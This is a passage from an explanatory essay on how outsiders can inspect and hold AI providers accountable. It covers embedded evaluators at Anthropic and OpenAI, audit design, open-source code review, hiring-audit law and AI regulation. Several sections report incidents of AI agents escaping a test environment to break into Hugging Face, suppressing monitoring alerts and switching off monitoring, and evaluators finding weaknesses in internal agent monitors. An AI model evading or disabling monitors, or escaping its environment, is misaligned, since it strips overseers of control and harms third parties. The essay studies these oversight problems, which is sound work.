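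According to Reuters, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
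| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may publicly challenge | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

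Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its appointment, because Anthropic selected METR and sets the conditions, while a bank can neither choose nor dismiss its inspectors.

For the libraries, the most important exclusion is customer data. If their help desk ran on Claude, METR's team could examine how Anthropic makes decisions about its safeguards, but it could not read the pupil's question or count how many similar questions the filter had blocked. This protects readers' privacy, but it also means that even an evaluator with almost as much access as an employee may learn nothing about how a filter treats library readers.

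Anthropic has let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR run privacy-preserving analyses of roughly 250,000 conversations with its Claude chatbot and coding tool. Anthropic reports that it released the aggregate data and had a contractual right to review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that could help people break its rules. With a similar tool, an auditor might be able to count blocked history questions at a library without reading any of them. The libraries would have to ask for that count, because the three research groups chose what to study.

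Accenture is paid for its role. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Reuters reported in mid-October that the details of Faculty's access and reporting had not been settled when Anthropic made the announcement. Anthropic says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

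OpenAI has made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's general position is that it and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing, and that the assessor should disclose its methods and conflicts of interest and control the findings. OpenAI keeps the right to protect sensitive information, so how much the assessor controls depends on what counts as sensitive.

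Some of this work tests safety mechanisms. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested the company's internal system for monitoring its AI agents for misbehaviour. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several in a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March. Customers of either company could not have run these tests, because the monitors cover systems that only employees use.

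### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

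Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic replied that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

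The two sides may be describing the same terms, since a company can leave the conclusions to the evaluator and still decide which evidence appears with them. A confidentiality clause gives the company little influence if it covers only a list of passwords, but a great deal if it covers anything the company has not published.

A public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, sets minimum conditions for an appointed auditor's work: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's proposals, published the day before Anthropic's announcement, add private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

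Private interviews matter because embedded evaluators learn a lot from conversation. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Two former OpenAI employees have linked dismissals there to contact with evaluators, and the company disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell from the two accounts who is right. But an employee who only suspects that such contact is dangerous may say less, and the evaluators could not know what they had missed.

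From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The resulting report, which was redacted, is METR's largest published study of the company. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

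That result shows some of the benefits of access. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models the public had never seen. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed is not the same as the whole company's.

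Readers cannot check the rest of the reasoning so easily. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR lists the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. A second expert might therefore have read the same evidence differently without the public knowing.

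Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. The study began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, so its redactions may not be typical of later ones under that arrangement.

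Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, takes the opposite view. Cotra thinks the science is too immature for talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because companies do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring that risk. Researchers need to see the evidence itself, not only an evaluator's judgement, to develop such standards.

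McCandlish's argument is plausible for a study of how to speed up AI research, because the evidence in such a study is the valuable secret. It would be much weaker for a filter's error rate on history questions, which would not help competitors build a faster model. Cotra's objection also applies less to filters, because auditors can already measure their error rates. A provider would need a better reason to redact such figures than those offered in either debate.

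METR has published unwelcome conclusions under these terms. In May 2026, it found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If an evaluator needs approval to publish, conclusions like these might never become public.

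The need for approval also changes the value of good news. Suppose a poor filter has a 20% chance of getting a favourable review from any one evaluator. If the provider commissions three independent reviews and can suppress the bad ones, the chance that at least one favourable review appears is

1 − 0.8³,

or about 49%. A library that sees only the published review has no way to tell this from a single honest success. The problem shrinks if everyone knows in advance which reviews are under way. Anthropic announced SecureBio's review while it was still in progress, so people would notice if no report ever came out.

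### Money, access and independence

Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial part. It is funded by donations and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, although AI companies have given it free access and tokens (credit for using their models). In August 2026 it announced that it had received about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, so it could financially afford to lose any one company's goodwill.

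An appointed auditor cannot work without access, and each company controls access to its own systems. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

METR and Redwood Research have described that pressure. They investigated an incident in which AI agents powered by OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open-weight models. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got and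 said that, apart from the redacted information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

This candour is a reason to trust the report more, but it is also evidence that evaluators may soften a text even when no one can veto it. If the evaluators had gone home after two days as planned, they would have written their report from incomplete transcripts.

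A paid evaluator such as Accenture has an additional reason to keep the client happy. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, so payment alone does not make a review worthless. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer, and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

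The companies are right to worry about leaks, and an evaluator that handles secrets carelessly would damage the arrangement. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they refer to by code names. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes that attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

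These precautions make it harder to find evaluators who are both independent and experienced. An evaluator who has worked at several companies can compare their safeguards, but may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would reduce that risk, but would also leave fewer people who could recognise that one company's monitoring is unusually weak.

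### What a library can infer from a report

Suppose the provider of the libraries' filter appoints an auditor, who publishes a favourable report. The libraries need five facts before they rely on it. The middle column shows what an auditor might write in such a report.

| Fact | Example | What the libraries could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Harmful requests in English; no harmless questions | They might assume that the filter treats history questions well |
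| Access | The filter's verdicts and scores, but no training data or complaint records | They might assume that the auditor had looked for the cause of errors |
| Version | The filter with a given hash, with its threshold at 0.80 | They might apply the findings to a filter that nobody tested |
| Redactions | Two passages on attack methods removed; the conclusions do not depend on them | They might mistake missing evidence for an absence of problems |
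| Expiry | Valid until the weights, threshold or rule change, and for six months at most | They might rely on findings that no longer apply |

The auditor in this example tested whether harmful messages got through, so even a flawless result would not tell the pupil's librarian how many harmless ones were blocked. The stated scope should therefore include what the auditor did not test. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of a related mistake, in which an assessor tests one component and draws conclusions about the whole service. For example, the auditor might clear the provider's filter while a second filter, run by the cloud company, kept blocking harmless questions.

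The access statement should cover time as well as material, since an auditor could report finding no serious weakness after either five days or twenty. It should also distinguish what the auditor observed from what the provider asserted. For example, "the filter blocked 4 of 300 harmless questions in our test" is the auditor's evidence, while "the provider reports a false-positive rate of 1.3%" is the provider's claim, even though the two rates are almost the same.

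A product name is too vague to identify the audited version, because safeguards can differ between the test and the release while the model keeps its name, as the GPT-5.5 case shows. A hash of the weights, the threshold and the rule would let the libraries compare the audited filter with an attested one, or at least with the provider's signed commitment.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a model for describing redactions. It gives the exact dates of the assessment, names the four participating companies, and states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is much more useful to readers than unexplained redactions. METR's November study of Anthropic was far more heavily redacted but disclosed this just as openly, so readers know to treat its estimate as expert judgement that outsiders have not checked.

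A library can roughly rate a clean audit report by asking what would have happened if the auditor had found a serious fault. The report is some evidence if the auditor could have published the fault without approval. It is much weaker evidence if the provider could have blocked publication, or removed the fault from the report as a trade secret with no one allowed to mention the removal.

Audit findings can go out of date quickly because a provider can change its filter faster than anyone can audit it. If the provider updates the filter every week and an auditor spends 20 business days examining it, the findings will be about four versions out of date before the auditor starts writing the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. It also recommends occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as how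 a company makes decisions, fresh reviews after major changes, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

The libraries could do some of that monitoring themselves if the auditor published the 300 harmless questions from its test. After each update, they could send the filter those questions and compare its verdicts with the ones the auditor recorded. Matching verdicts would not replace a new audit, but if the filter blocked 20 of the questions after blocking only 4 in the audit, the libraries would know that the report no longer described the filter their readers were using.

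## Whether inspection leads to correction

Even if the libraries' tests show and an appointed auditor confirms that the filter blocks too many history questions, only someone who controls the filter can change it. Whether they do depends on who hears about the fault and what power those people have over the provider.

### A duty to answer

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) presents a framework for judging the institutions of the European Union. It uses "forum" to mean whoever an actor must explain its conduct to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

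The Ex Libris case had some of these elements. The librarians asked questions and passed judgement, and the company replied. But the company seems to have been free to decide how much to explain, and the librarians never got a comprehensive answer. Bovens would not call that accountability, because the actor must have an obligation to explain, even if only an informal one.

The consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity, and it is enough that the actor might face them. Someone other than the forum can impose them. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but a parliament can take them up and put pressure on a minister. The librarians therefore don't need the power to fine anyone, as long as they can reach somebody who has it.

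Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and consultation, which people often confuse with it. Publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinize it. Consultation is also insufficient, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. If the provider invited librarians to a workshop on next year's filter policy, it would still owe them an explanation for last year's blocked questions.

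Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the idea that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. One of the ten limits they describe is that transparency may have no connection to power, so that a disclosure changes nothing. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, add that an organisation that shares all its documents and code is still not transparent if the relevant people cannot understand them. They conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a "critical audience".

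Access to a mechanism leads to a repair only if somebody inspects it, understands what is wrong, gets a hearing, and can compel a change or find someone who can. As an invented example, suppose people look for 60% of a filter's faults, understand 80% of those they look for, get a hearing for half of those, and obtain a correction in a quarter of the cases heard. The provider then corrects 6% of the faults (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). If people looked for every fault, the figure would rise to only 10%. If every hearing led to a correction, it would rise to 24%. Opening a mechanism to inspection may therefore achieve little when a later step usually fails.

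### Whether anyone reads open code

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. In 2011 a German graduate student, working as a volunteer, added a feature called Heartbeat. One computer sends a short message and the other sends it back, to show that the connection still works. Each message includes its own length, and the new code did not check that the length was correct. Anyone could send a five-letter message, give its length as 64,000 characters, and get back the five letters plus almost 64,000 characters of whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

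One of OpenSSL's core developers reviewed the code change that introduced Heartbleed but missed the fault. It reached users in March 2012, and nobody reported it to the project until April 2014. Schneier points out in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used the software for free, and none took the time to review the code after its release. Digital Trends counted 11 people behind OpenSSL, only one of whom worked on it full time. Kaminsky (2014), writing just after the disclosure, cited a Wall Street Journal report that donations in response had reached $841.

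After a Google researcher reported the fault, the OpenSSL project released a correction within a week. Almost all the delay came before anyone noticed the fault. Every company that used OpenSSL had the right to read the code, but each could assume someone else had.

The backdoor in xz, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, was deliberate and much better hidden. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers. The harmful code was disguised as test data. The instructions that activated it were in the packages people downloaded but not in the public source repository, so a volunteer who read only the repository would have missed them.

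Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. Openness helped, since anyone could take the program apart to find the cause of the delay. Most Linux users had not yet received the new version. But the discovery depended on one person deciding to look into a small delay. For a filter, the equivalent check is to compare the published source with what the provider distributes and runs, which is the purpose of reproducible builds and attestation.

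AI systems have since made it much easier to inspect code for faults. In August 2025, in the final of a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 faults the organisers had planted in open-source programs, as well as 18 real ones. In January 2026 OpenSSL published corrections for 12 security faults, all of which the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. Some were more than twenty years old, so they had gone unnoticed despite all the attention OpenSSL received after Heartbleed.

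These tools also make it easy to write convincing reports of faults that do not exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported faults at the end of January 2026, largely because worthless AI-written reports were taking up their time. For projects like curl, getting valid reports noticed may now be harder than finding people to inspect the code.

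AI review should help the libraries most with the code around the filter, including the parts that set the threshold and write the log. AI systems can also write thousands of test questions in Farsi or about local history. Librarians would still need to check a sample of the results before complaining, or the provider might dismiss their complaint, as curl's maintainers came to dismiss many AI-generated bug reports.

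### Naming the companies

Some of the best evidence that an audit can lead to correction comes from face analysis. In 2018, the Gender Shades study tested how well systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The auditors named the companies in the published results.

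In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
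| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to below those of the two companies that had not been named.

This was not a controlled experiment, and five companies are too few to rule out chance. The first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have been improving. The named companies may have been planning updates anyway. They also knew which kind of photograph the auditors would use, so part of the improvement may be specific to that test. Still, the largest gains came in the group where the first audit had found the worst results, as one would expect if the audit caused at least some of them.

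The auditors achieved this by sending in photographs and counting mistakes, without seeing any code, weights or training data. They did need a carefully labelled test set and companies that cared about their reputations.

A filter that blocks half of all questions about persecution would suit the same treatment, because anyone can repeat the test and the result is embarrassing. But the librarians would first have to know which company to name. In the Ex Libris case, they could name the vendor they dealt with, while the company that apparently ran the filter stayed in the background for months.

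### A duty to publish in New York

New York City adds fines to the pressure of public embarrassment. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results, and notify applicants. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day.

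The audits report impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Cen and Alur note that it also largely lets the auditor decide what access to obtain, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

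For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

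The study could not establish whether the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions for the law to apply. An employer without a posted audit might use no such software, might consider itself exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

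Almost all the published results were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many such tools, if not most, fell below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These employers had a good reason not to publish. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.7 could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Because enforcement relied on complaints, an employer that posted nothing was unlikely to pay even the fine.

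The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line about hiring software never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems.

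The department had taken those 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. This is a small success for outside inspection, because the researchers' work reached the regulator. But the lists contained companies that had published an audit, so the department checked employers that had at least tried to comply and did not check those that had posted nothing.

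After the review, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint procedures and more technical help, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. However, three in four test calls were misdirected, so a lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance.

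*Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. If Timko and Schmidt are right, the city could do more without a new law.

A law on safety filters could avoid the worst of these problems by requiring every organisation that uses a filter to register it, including those that consider themselves exempt. It would then be clear which organisations use a filter but have no published audit. The law could also protect a provider that publishes a bad error rate for a limited time while it corrects the fault, so that providers would have less to lose by publishing the rate than by withholding it.

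### What the libraries can do themselves

The libraries have several ways to obtain a correction without waiting for a regulator, and most require less access than one might expect.

| Lever | Does it require an inspectable filter? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Run or alter their own copy | Yes | Hardware, skilled staff and a licence that permits changes |
| Switch to another vendor | No, if they can test both | A better alternative and money to move |
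| Enforce contract terms | No for error rates; yes for causes and versions | Bargaining power before they sign |
| Publicise the fault | No | A clear result and a company that cares |
| Complain to a regulator | No, though it helps | A rule that covers the fault, and a working complaint process |
| Sue | No; a court can order disclosure | Money, time and a legal claim |

The libraries can repair the filter without anyone's consent only if they have their own copy, such as one of the open guard models. But they then also take on the work and the blame. If a rule they rewrite lets through instructions for building a weapon, no vendor will be responsible for correcting it.

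The libraries can choose a new vendor just by comparing results, but the new service may rent its filter from the same cloud company. They should therefore test history questions on the new service before moving. A vendor has a reason to listen if it knows its customers can leave, but it can respond more slowly if replacing its catalogue software would take years.

A contract can oblige the provider to correct faults, a protection the Ex Libris librarians lacked. For example, it could limit wrongful blocks to 2% of harmless history questions and let the libraries test 300 of them each quarter. A filter that just meets the limit would block six on average. If the contract treats 11 or more wrongful blocks as a breach, that filter would fail only about 4% of the tests by chance. The contract could then give the provider 30 days to correct the fault and cut the fee by a tenth for each month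 it remains after that, all without requiring the provider to reveal its weights.

Public bodies have some extra leverage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* suggests that government agencies make their contracts for automated decision-making conditional on sharing data. A single library may be too small to insist on such terms, but a consortium that buys for several hundred libraries has a better chance of getting them.

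Publicity may have helped prompt Clarivate to change the filter settings in the Ex Libris case, but the published accounts do not establish why it did so, and the librarians had no way to speed up the change.

If the libraries can inspect the filter, they can make a more precise demand. They can name the violence threshold, give the setting that would let through 90 of the 100 blocked questions, and report how many harmful messages that setting would also let through. This is harder to dismiss than a general complaint that the filter blocks history questions, which the provider can answer with a promise to look into it. The libraries can also check later whether the provider changed the setting or only exempted the questions on their list.

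### What the law provides

Regulators can demand evidence that a company would not give to any customer. How much they can demand, and what happens if the company refuses, varies a great deal.

| Instrument | Who can obtain evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Auditors whom the companies choose, and company directors | None |
| California's SB 53 | The public, through published safety plans; the state, through incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
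| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | Regulators, and approved researchers studying the largest platforms | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board make sure problems are corrected. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review explains that it has no legal force and names no agency to supervise compliance. The accord does not specify who counts as independent or require the companies to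 publish the results.

In Bovens's terms, the forum is a committee of the company's own directors. They can ask questions and may be able to compel a change, so the arrangement is more than public relations. But a library would learn of a fault only if the company or its evaluator chose to publish it. The accord has had some practical effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI that same week, so the accord was probably not the only pressure.

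Federal testing of models also depends largely on companies' agreement. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected in May that a proposed government review would not necessarily stop a release, and argued that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that the government met the leading AI companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, but kept its rulebook private. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether companies follow those rules.

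SB 53 was the first US state law aimed at developers of the most advanced models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Seth and Sankarapu point out that it doesn't require an outside judgement on safety or a way to shut models down, both of which an earlier, vetoed bill would have required. They go too far in adding that it dropped civil penalties, since the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But outsiders have no right to see the evidence behind a developer's published claims.

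The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Seth and Sankarapu rate independent verification under these rules as partly achievable, because outsiders could in principle get the necessary access under supervision. They rate SB 53 lower, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that independent evaluators do not normally have.

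Both laws focus on severe harm from powerful models, and a filter that blocks too many of a pupil's history questions is unlikely to cause harm that severe. The libraries might find more help in consumer, equality or contract law, depending on what the provider promised and which users the filter disadvantages.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to giving outsiders a right to inspect. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, in order to study risks to society. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The platforms must also let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

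That fine penalizes companies for refusing access, which no voluntary arrangement does. It does not show that access leads to correction, because researchers still have to find a fault and persuade someone to act on it. The right of access also applies only to very large platforms, so it would usually not cover a company that supplies filters to libraries, even if those filters blocked many readers.

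### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The suit alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These are incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks. Bonta's office had served the company with an investigative subpoena in October.

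The complaint also draws on OpenAI's publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. It also mentions a later research paper in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta alleges that the full extent of the violations remains unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough.

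The state got this evidence through disclosure, backed by its power to demand more. Customers could not have gathered it by sending test messages, because the incidents happened on OpenAI's own systems. The state then relied on two broad legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, so it did not need a law setting a standard for test environments.

The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count violations by, for example, the number of people the company misled. The order to change its practices is likely to matter more than the penalty, however the court counts violations.

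OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The company's objection raises a problem like the one in New York. If a developer that reports 80 incidents gets sued, while a rival with poor records appears to have had none, other developers may look less carefully for incidents. But a promise never to use a company's reports against it would remove the consequences. One solution is to punish concealment much more heavily than the reported incident. This works only if inspectors, whistleblowers or victims have a fair chance of exposing what a company leaves out.

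### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers think private organisations could do this inspection better than a government department. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes that governments license independent verification organisations. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a short paper on the Minnesota legislature's website, explains the idea in four steps:

1. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, after hearing from the public.
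2. It licenses expert bodies that are independent of the industry.
3. These bodies develop technical criteria, update them as the technology changes, and test the systems of companies that volunteer.
4. Companies that pass receive a seal of approval, and a state may add some protection from lawsuits.

A company whose standards fell would lose its certificate, and a verifier that stopped being independent would lose its licence. Supporters argue that legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules and that ordinary regulation changes too slowly. Supporters also expect safer companies to gain customers. The libraries could use a certificate with a clear scope in place of a test that they have no staff to run.

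Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the market would reward lenient verifiers, and compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if they didn't get the top rating they wanted. The agencies had government approval, just as the verifiers would. But the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while an agency that stayed strict would have lost business at once.

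Verifiers could face strong financial pressure to be lenient. Suppose a verifier has ten clients who each pay $1 million a year. If it fails one client's filter, that client leaves and the verifier loses $1 million a year. If it passes a filter that should have failed, it risks its licence and all $10 million. On average, leniency is more profitable when the chance of losing the licence is below one in ten. If the regulator rarely rechecks certificates, the chance will be far lower than that.

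The usual remedy is to assign verifiers at random, so that a company cannot choose its own. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition meant to make verifiers improve their methods. Fathom's version also lacks the power to impose penalties, which an earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would give private regulators.

Scholl is right about the incentive, but random assignment may do less harm than the objection suggests. Verifiers could still compete for their licences, and a government could give more work to those whose findings hold up when others repeat the tests. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, included random assignment in an experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit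 when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

A regulator in Gujarat could already punish factories that exceeded the limit, so truthful reports could lead to penalties. A seal for AI filters would need similar enforcement. If a lenient verifier certified the libraries' filter, the promised protection from lawsuits might prevent a reader harmed by it from suing, even though the test had never included the relevant questions. A state could limit the protection to the faults the verifier tested for, and withdraw it when the provider changes the filter.
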